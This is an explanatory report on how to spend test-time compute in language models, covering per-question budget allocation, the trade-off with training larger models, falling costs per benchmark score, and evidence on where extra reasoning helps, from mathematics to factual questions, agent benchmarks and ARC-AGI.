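A developer can put the same compute into sampling more answers, revising an answer, or using a larger model that answers once. Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of test-time compute on each question, and when that compute would be better used in training.

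### Choosing a plan for each question

Suppose a system may write 16 answers to a question. It could write 16 independent ones, write one and revise it 15 times, or start four and revise each of them three times. If $\theta$ stands for such a plan and $N$ for the budget, the best plan for question $q$ is

$$\theta^*_q(N) = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \Pr_{y\sim \mathrm{Target}(\theta,N,q)}\big[\,y = y^*(q)\,\big].$$

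$y^*(q)$ is the correct answer, and $\mathrm{Target}(\theta,N,q)$ is the distribution of final answers when the model follows plan $\theta$. The best plan is the one most likely to produce the correct answer to that question. Nobody can solve for this plan directly on a new question, because the correct answer is unknown. Snell and colleagues therefore sorted questions by difficulty and looked for the plan that worked best at each level.

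To measure difficulty, the researchers had the model write 2,048 answers to each of the 500 questions in MATH-500. They ranked the questions by the share of answers that were correct and divided them into five equal levels. These levels predicted the effect of test-time compute better than MATH's own difficulty labels did. For each level, the researchers picked the best plan on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Each level has only 100 questions, so each choice of plan relied on about 50.

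A real system can't count its right answers because it doesn't know which ones are right, so the researchers also tried a version that sorts questions by the average score a verifier gives to the same 2,048 answers. It performed about as well for most compute budgets.

### What worked at each level

The model, Google's PaLM 2-S*, could not revise or check mathematics well without further training. The researchers trained it to revise using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, and they trained a verifier to score each step of a solution.

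The study compared best-of-N with beam search, which uses the verifier to drop weak partial solutions along the way. On questions at the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew. The verifier was already mostly right about these questions, so more search mainly found solutions that it wrongly scored highly, such as ones that ended in repetitive steps or had only one or two steps. On levels 3 and 4, where the model seldom reached a right answer unaided, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On level 5, neither method made much progress.

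With 128 answers per question, the model did best on easier questions when it spent the whole budget on revising, presumably because its first attempt was already close. On harder questions, it did best with a mixture of separate starts and revisions, since the first approach might be wrong. The trained model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the system used the verifier or a vote to choose from the whole sequence rather than always returning the last answer.

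Choosing the test-time method by a question's difficulty level saved up to three quarters of the compute used by best-of-N. With search, 16 answers per question did nearly as well as best-of-N with 64. With revision, 64 answers did better than best-of-N with 256.

These savings leave out the compute needed to estimate difficulty. Writing 2,048 answers for that estimate takes eight times the largest budget in the experiments and 128 times the 16-answer budget. Snell and colleagues point out that a system could reuse those answers when it solves the question, but generating them already exceeds every budget tested. The fourfold figure therefore applies to a system that can judge difficulty with almost no compute.

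The result also comes from one benchmark and one model with special training. In *SETS*, Chen and colleagues divided the budget between new samples and rounds of self-correction, without training a verifier or a reviser. On two planning tasks, more rounds raised accuracy at a fixed token budget, with smaller gains after four. Two rounds of correction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 77.1% to 90.1% on trip planning but lowered it from 94.8% to 93.0% on MATH-500, where only 15% of the answers it flagged as wrong were wrong. MATH-500 is easy for that model, so revision seems to suit easy questions only when there is a good way to choose between the old answer and the new one.

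### Moving compute between questions

Snell and colleagues gave every question the same budget and varied only how the model used it. Later methods also move samples from one question to another. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a simple rule for this from Damani and colleagues. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being right, and the question has already had $k$ samples, one more raises the chance of at least one right answer by

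$$\big[1-(1-p)^{k+1}\big]-\big[1-(1-p)^{k}\big] = p\,(1-p)^k.$$

The gain from one more sample is the chance that all the earlier samples failed and the new one succeeds. This gain shrinks with every sample, so the best allocation gives each new sample to the question where the gain is largest. The following example applies this rule to 12 samples and three questions.

| Question | Chance per sample | Samples, even split | Samples, by the rule |
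|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 4 | 2 |
| Medium | 30% | 4 | 8 |
| Hard | 2% | 4 | 2 |
| Expected number solved | | 1.84 | 1.97 |

Questions of medium difficulty get most of the samples. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), if a question has had $m$ samples, the next one helps most when $p$, the chance that a single sample is correct, is $1/(m+1)$. After four samples, for example, another sample helps most on a question the model gets right 20% of the time. Very hard questions get a large share only when the total budget is large, because they get samples only once the other questions are nearly certain to have a right answer.

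*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern on MATH. With an average budget of 1.5 per question, where 1 is a single pass, the best allocation gave almost all questions at difficulty level 2 a single pass. It gave 10% to 15% of questions at levels 3 and 4 a budget of 4 or 8. A small model trained to predict the best budget closely reproduced this pattern.

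The gain also depends on the mix of questions. Bae (2026) notes in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* that, for tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the average difficulty of the workload matters. If nearly all the questions are easy, or nearly all are hopeless, a better allocation can improve little on an even split.

All of this requires an estimate of $p$, and an estimate from a few samples can mislead. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation* draws a few samples for each question, then allocates the rest of the budget based on how much their answers disagree. If they all agree, the question gets no more samples. On the cookie problem, half of the model's samples give 3, which is wrong, and 40% give 6, which is right. Three initial samples would all give 3 with a probability of 12.5% and all give 6 with a probability of 6.4%, so when the method stops early on this question, it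 is about twice as likely to have the wrong answer as the right one.

Like pass@k, the formula for the gain assumes there is a way to recognise the right answer. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) makes the same assumption in a scheme that stops early on easy questions and keeps sampling answers to the rest.

### Effort settings

Many current models let the user or developer set how much the model reasons before it answers. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a thinking budget of 24,576 tokens. A limit can cut the reasoning off, but a developer can also train the model to fit its reasoning within the limit. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes LCPO, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to a length that the user requests. The survey adds that adjusting effort automatically,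 like dividing samples among questions, works only as well as the difficulty estimates it relies on.

Reasoning learned in training seems to be a better use of tokens than a procedure added afterwards, such as *SETS*. With the same token budget, a model using *SETS* in its ordinary mode did worse than the same model in thinking mode with a plain majority vote. Adding *SETS* to thinking mode brought substantial further gains.

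A newer model at low reasoning effort can match an older one that reasons at length. gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which retells figures from a researcher at Epoch AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at low effort matched an earlier model's score of 27% with about 5 million tokens instead of 43 million. The two models also differ in training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort.

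### Is it cheaper to train a larger model?

To compare test-time compute with a larger model, Snell and colleagues count the arithmetic operations in both training and use. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens takes about $6ND_{\text{train}}$ operations, and generating $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens takes about $2ND_{\text{inf}}$. (From here on, $N$ is the number of parameters, not of answers.) A model $M$ times larger, trained on the same data and writing one answer to each question, multiplies both costs by $M$. If the small model may generate $k$ times as many tokens for the same total, then

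$$6ND_{\text{train}} + k\cdot 2ND_{\text{inf}} = M\,\big(6ND_{\text{train}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}\big).$$

Dividing by $2ND_{\text{inf}}$ and writing $R$ for $D_{\text{inf}}/D_{\text{train}}$ gives

$$k = M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}.$$

The first term is there because each token from the small model takes $M$ times less compute. The second is the compute saved on training, spread over all the tokens users will ever request.

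Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes $6\times10^{21}$ operations, and training one 14 times larger on the same tokens takes $84\times10^{21}$. If answering every future question once takes 1 trillion tokens, so that $R=1$, generating the answers takes $2\times10^{21}$ operations with the small model and $28\times10^{21}$ with the large one. The large model then uses $112\times10^{21}$ operations in total. With the same total, the small model has $106\times10^{21}$ left after training, enough to generate 53 times as many tokens per question. If users need ten times as many answers, it can generate only about 18 times as many tokens per question.

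| $R$ | Tokens the small model may use for each token from the large one ($M=14$) | Part that comes from cheaper training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 244 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 49 |
| 1 | 53 | 39 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 |
| 22 | 16 | 2 |

Heavy use favours the large model because it spreads the small model's saving in training compute over more answers. As $R$ grows, the allowance falls towards 14, and the small model's only remaining advantage is that it uses less compute per token. By the same formula, a small model that needs 64 times as many tokens to match the large one uses less total compute only while $R$ is below $39/(64-14)$, or 0.78. If it needs 14 times as many or fewer, it never uses more compute than the large model.

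Snell and colleagues compared a small model given extra test-time compute with a larger model at $R$ = 0.16, 0.79 and 22. When use was light, the small model generally did better on difficulty levels 1 to 3, and sometimes on level 4. The large model was usually better on the hardest questions, and with heavy use it was better on more of the levels. The small model therefore does best when a developer needs relatively few answers, for example to generate data for further training.

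Several choices in the comparison favour the small model:

- The large model wrote a single answer, taking the most probable token at each step, while the small one had up to 256 tries and a trained verifier or reviser.
- The researchers used the known answers to sort the questions into levels for this test.
- They measured test-time budgets in generated answers, which leaves out the work of scoring them.
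- The large model trained on no more data than the small one, although a developer with 14 times the compute would normally increase both size and data.

The assumption that the large model answers only once matters most, because large models now also reason at length or answer several times. If the large model writes $j$ answers to each question, the small model's allowance becomes $jM + 3(M-1)/R$ answers. With $M=14$, $R=1$ and $j=16$, the small model gets 263 answers, or 16.4 for each answer from the large model, compared with 53 when the large model answers once. Giving test-time compute to both models lowers this ratio, as heavier use does, because training becomes a smaller share of the total compute.

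### Planning for test-time compute before training

Snell and colleagues took the small model as given. A developer who expects to sample many answers could instead train a different model from the start. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule is meant to produce the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, and it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward.

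Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add the number of samples to that calculation. They choose the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of samples $k$ together, under two limits:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}.$$

A model half the size can train on twice as much data and draw twice as many samples for the same money. Each sample is usually a little worse, but there are more of them. One of their two forecasting methods extends the formula behind the Chinchilla rule by a term for the samples:

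$$\hat L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the predicted average of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$, so lower is better, and the researchers fit the other constants to 106 small models. A smaller $N$ lowers the fourth term, because the limit on inference sets $k = C_{\text{inf}}/2N$. By their second method, which predicts pass@k directly, the best choice is also a much smaller model trained for much longer.

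They then trained 21 such models to test the forecast. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, the best of them had 37 million parameters. It was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or roughly 3,100 per parameter, and its inference budget allowed 27 samples. The best model trained by the usual rule had 455 million parameters and about 21 training tokens per parameter, and its inference budget allowed two samples. The table gives pass@k in percent, with each model's size.

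| Task | Small model, trained for longer | Best model by the usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9 (37M) | 27.3 (455M) |
| Simple reasoning, synthetic | 57.9 (37M) | 18.4 (901M) |
| SciQ, science questions | 1.2 (37M) | 0.22 (611M) |
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 0.14 (149M) | 0.07 (611M) |

The small models outscored the larger ones on all eight tasks, and still did after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training questions. On SciQ, for example, the small model scored 66.8% and the larger one 57.6% after one kind of fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, the recommended training was somewhat shorter, but still far longer than under the Chinchilla rule.

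This is good evidence of the direction of the effect but weak evidence of its size for large models, because every model tested had fewer than 1 billion parameters and several scores before fine-tuning were close to zero. Pass@k also assumes perfect selection among the small model's 27 samples. With a vote or a faulty verifier, the best model would presumably be larger. Developers already train small models well past the Chinchilla rule to make them cheaper to run, and repeated sampling gives them another reason to do so. Google, for example, trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, about 890 per parameter.

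### How fast the cost of a score falls

Any such calculation soon goes out of date, because newer models reach the same score for much less. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score for 0.04 cents a question.

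The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. After two years, the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can at first charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

If costs fall 13-fold a year, a score that now costs 53 times as much as a single answer would cost the same as today's single answer in about 19 months. A developer who can wait may therefore do better with a newer model than with extra samples or a larger current model, while one who needs the score now can pay much more to get it through test-time compute.

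Estimates of how fast costs are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate at 5- to 10-fold a year and finds that much of the progress at the frontier came from models that cost more to run. It also cites an earlier estimate by Erol and colleagues that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality. The adjusted price roughly halved each year, a much slower fall than Epoch AI found. This is probably partly because Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. When Zhu left out benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the annual rate of decline, 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, shifted by 0.49.

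Zhu found no continuing fall in the price per completed task. For buyers who switched to reasoning models, the number of tokens per task rose faster than the price per token fell.

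## Do test-time gains hold outside the benchmarks where they were shown?

Most of the evidence for test-time compute comes from mathematics competitions and short programs. Reasoning models also do well on many other tasks, but developers improve the training of these models at the same time, so a high score alone doesn't show that test-time compute produced it. To isolate the effect, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only how much it may generate.

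Several studies have examined this question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) released 1.4 million sampled answers in competition mathematics and graduate-level subjects. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, compared eight kinds of task, including route planning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed the largest budgets, up to 100 million tokens per task. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

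| Task | Model | Change in budget | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | gpt-oss-20b | 1,800 → 37,300 tokens | 32.9% → 73.0% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | R1-32B | 2,000 → 10,000 tokens | 41.4% → 55.6% |
| Easy route planning | GPT-4o | repeated attempts, perfect checker | 42% → 95% |
| Hard-to-find facts, no search tool | GPT-5 mini | nearly 20 times the reasoning tokens | none |
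| Hard-to-find facts, with search | GPT-5 mini | more reasoning and searching | 41.2% → 53.0% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | six models | 1 million → 10 million tokens | +11.7 points |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | six models | 64,000 → 5 million tokens | +11.9 points |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | six models | 16,000 → 10 million tokens | +0.3 points |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | six models | 7.3 million → 10 million tokens | +1.3 points |
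| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | six models | 16 million → 30 million tokens | +0.3 points |

The GPQA figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who used budget forcing to set the length of the reasoning. The results for six models are averages from McFadyen and colleagues, and their gains are measured from the largest budget that published evaluations usually allow. A small gain can therefore mean that the usual budget was already large enough, as it probably was for the two software benchmarks.

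### Mathematics and science

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers per setting to each of 186 problems from five competitions. Three of the competitions took place after OpenAI released the model in August 2025, so contamination can't explain the results on those.

| Effort | Tokens per answer | One answer | Vote over 80 | pass@80 |
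|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,781 | 32.9% | 45.7% | 72.6% |
| Medium | 12,341 | 62.8% | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| High | 37,264 | 73.0% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Longer reasoning used tokens much more effectively here than voting did. A vote over 80 low-effort answers took about 142,000 tokens per problem and scored 17 points lower than a single medium-effort answer of 12,000 tokens. Even when a stronger model graded the 80 answers and picked the best, accuracy reached only 58.1%. Returns shrank at the highest effort level, where tripling the tokens added 10 points, but 16% of the high-effort answers hit the length limit, so a higher limit might have raised accuracy further.

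The same study also covers broad knowledge and symbolic reasoning, using MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language tasks. On these benchmarks, 27 models answered each question only once, so the results can be used to compare models but not to measure the effect of extra compute.

Voting seems to carry over from mathematics to science. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Chronos, took plain votes over 128 samples from three models. Accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 8 to 13 on AIME 2025 and 5 to 8 on HMMT. The GPQA figures are less reliable, because the test probably used a small subset of the 198 questions. Every GPQA figure is a multiple of 1/480, which is consistent with sixteen repeats of 30 questions but not with sixteen repeats of the full set.

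### Questions of fact

Zhao and colleagues asked models factual questions without giving them a search tool, and told most of them to answer only when they were sure. For most models, more reasoning barely changed accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six points on one test when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smaller budget had cut their reasoning short.

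Models often gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share for gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new mistakes were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Two of the 14 models made fewer mistakes with more reasoning, mostly because they declined more often. For one of them, xAI's Grok-3 mini, 93% of the avoided mistakes on SimpleQA became refusals and 7% became right answers.

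In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a researcher received recognition from AAAI, a society for AI research. At low effort it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort it began with "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a website it could not open, and ended up "fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appears 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens. The growing number of wrong answers is better evidence of harm than how early they appear.

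Information theory helps explain why accuracy doesn't improve. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be any of $m$ possibilities and nothing in the question hints at which, as with an obscure person's birthday. If the trained model contains $I$ bits of information about the answer, then however long it reasons and however many samples it draws,

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}.$$

For a birthday, $m$ is 365 and $\log_2 m$ is about 8.5, so a model with three bits of information about the date can't be right more than 47% of the time. The bound is loose, since it allows 12% for a model with no information, when guessing would give 0.3%. It is useful because it holds however much compute the model uses. It doesn't apply to mathematics, where the question itself determines the answer and the model only has to work it out.

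A search tool removes the limit, because the model can then use extra compute to find new information. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With search, a larger budget raised accuracy by 12 points and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the larger budget left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 points.

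### How far do agents improve with a larger budget?

Because agents work over many turns, they can use far more tokens than a model that writes one answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could run code on FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, but had no tools for the medical and expert questions. When the text grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and in half of the runs it was told after each answer whether it was right.

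The researchers also reused data from two hacking tests. One has 71 separate tasks, and in each the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a network.

To decide whether a curve had flattened, they estimated its slope from the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percent and $B$ is the largest budget tested. They treated a slope below one point per tenfold increase as flat.

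- On medical conversations, the curves of all six models flattened within 16,000 tokens.
- On expert questions without feedback, five of the six flattened somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.
- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving up to 10 million tokens.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, some curves were flat at 30 million tokens and others were still rising, with no clear pattern by age.
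- On command-line tasks, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.
- On the separate hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.
- On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, and Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

The threshold for "still improving" is low, since one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points for the last doubling. Each curve on the command-line tasks is based on 430 runs, so two more successes are enough to meet the threshold. The average gain on those tasks between 7.3 and 10 million tokens was 1.3 points, which is real but small for nearly 3 million extra tokens per run.

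A flat curve can also result from the experiment's design more than from the model's limits. The program ended a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except the command-line tasks, so most runs never used the whole budget. A different way of prompting the model to try something new might have extended the gains.

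The scoring is also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which. A user who takes the first or last answer would do worse. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs that had no feedback by their first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

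### One long run or ten short ones?

Using the same runs, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that had the whole budget with ten runs that had a tenth each.

| Benchmark | One long run | Any of ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs move ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Expert questions | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Command-line tasks | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
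| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Short runs work well when a question needs only one answer. When the model has to explore files, run code and fix its mistakes, a tenth of the budget is often too little to finish, so splitting the budget helps only when the total is very large. Splitting has also become less useful as models have improved. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though this result comes from only 12 problems.

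### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that ARC Prize designed to be unfamiliar to the model. In the first two versions, the model works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The third, released in 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goal the model has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, so readers can see when a high score used a huge amount of compute.

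Results on the third version show that the software around a model can matter as much as the amount of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a total cost of $26,000, using standard software in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With software adapted to OpenAI's system, the same model scored 99.9% (EconoTimes, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, also with adapted software, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

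An earlier experiment suggests where the difference comes from. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept GPT-5.6's reasoning from one move to the next and had older material summarised when the text grew too long. On one game, leading models had solved at most the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. OpenAI reports that efficiency also improved. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to keep rediscovering the rules of the game, which wastes tokens.

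ARC Prize also runs a competition in which systems work offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Because the hardware is limited, better models and methods probably account for more of that rise than extra compute does. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and a 12-hour limit. Several agents independently wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent revised their solutions. Frieder also compressed a 176-billion-parameter open model to fit the hardware and trained the weights for one submission with reinforcement learning. He attributes the result to the combination of these methods, so the score can't be credited to test-time compute alone.

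### New problems and newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem whose proof it can't have recalled from memory. The conjecture is that every network that no single broken link can split in two has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice, as the four triangular faces of a tetrahedron do with its six edges. The proof is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show how much came from training and how much from the compute used on the problem. Separating the two would require running the same model with less compute, or an older model with the same amount.

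McFadyen and colleagues made the second comparison by giving successive generations of models equal budgets on benchmark tasks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis. On five, they also succeeded more often on the tasks they could solve, but they used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Much of the progress therefore comes from training, but a test with a small budget would miss some of it. On FrontierMath, for example, the newer models kept improving as the budget grew, after the older ones had stopped.

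The same mixture affects time horizons, a measure from the research group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. McFadyen and colleagues point out that METR also attributes progress mainly to greater reliability and an ability to handle longer or harder tasks. But longer tasks usually take more tokens, so a longer time horizon can reflect better training, a larger token budget or both.

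### What makes a task favourable

Extra compute helps most when answers can be checked. On the expert questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the model could not just try each option. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with it, 12.7 without), perhaps because a model that can run code can find some of its own mistakes.

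At the other extreme, in medical conversations, ten short attempts contained a good answer far more often than one long run did, but identifying that answer required a scoring guide that doctors had written for each conversation. Patients have no such guide, and using a faulty checker instead would reduce the gain.

In the Microsoft study, the gains from test-time compute varied widely across the eight kinds of task and generally shrank as the problems got harder. Even a perfect checker can only pick a correct answer if the model has produced one, and it barely helped GPT-4o on hard route-planning problems, despite a large gain on easy ones.

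The model also needs the relevant knowledge, or a way to look it up. Hariri and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b at high effort on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level subjects. The model averaged 76.8% accuracy in mathematics, where it can work out much of what it needs, and 21.3% in aquaculture, where answers depend more often on recalling facts.

Finally, the mistakes have to differ from one sample to the next. On 650 of the SuperGPQA questions, none of the model's 80 answers was right. With ten options per question, random guessing would miss the right one 80 times in a row on only about one question in 4,600. The model was therefore repeating the same few mistakes there. On another 341 questions, all 80 answers were right, so extra samples could not help. A system's choice among the samples could matter only on the remaining 2,609 questions.
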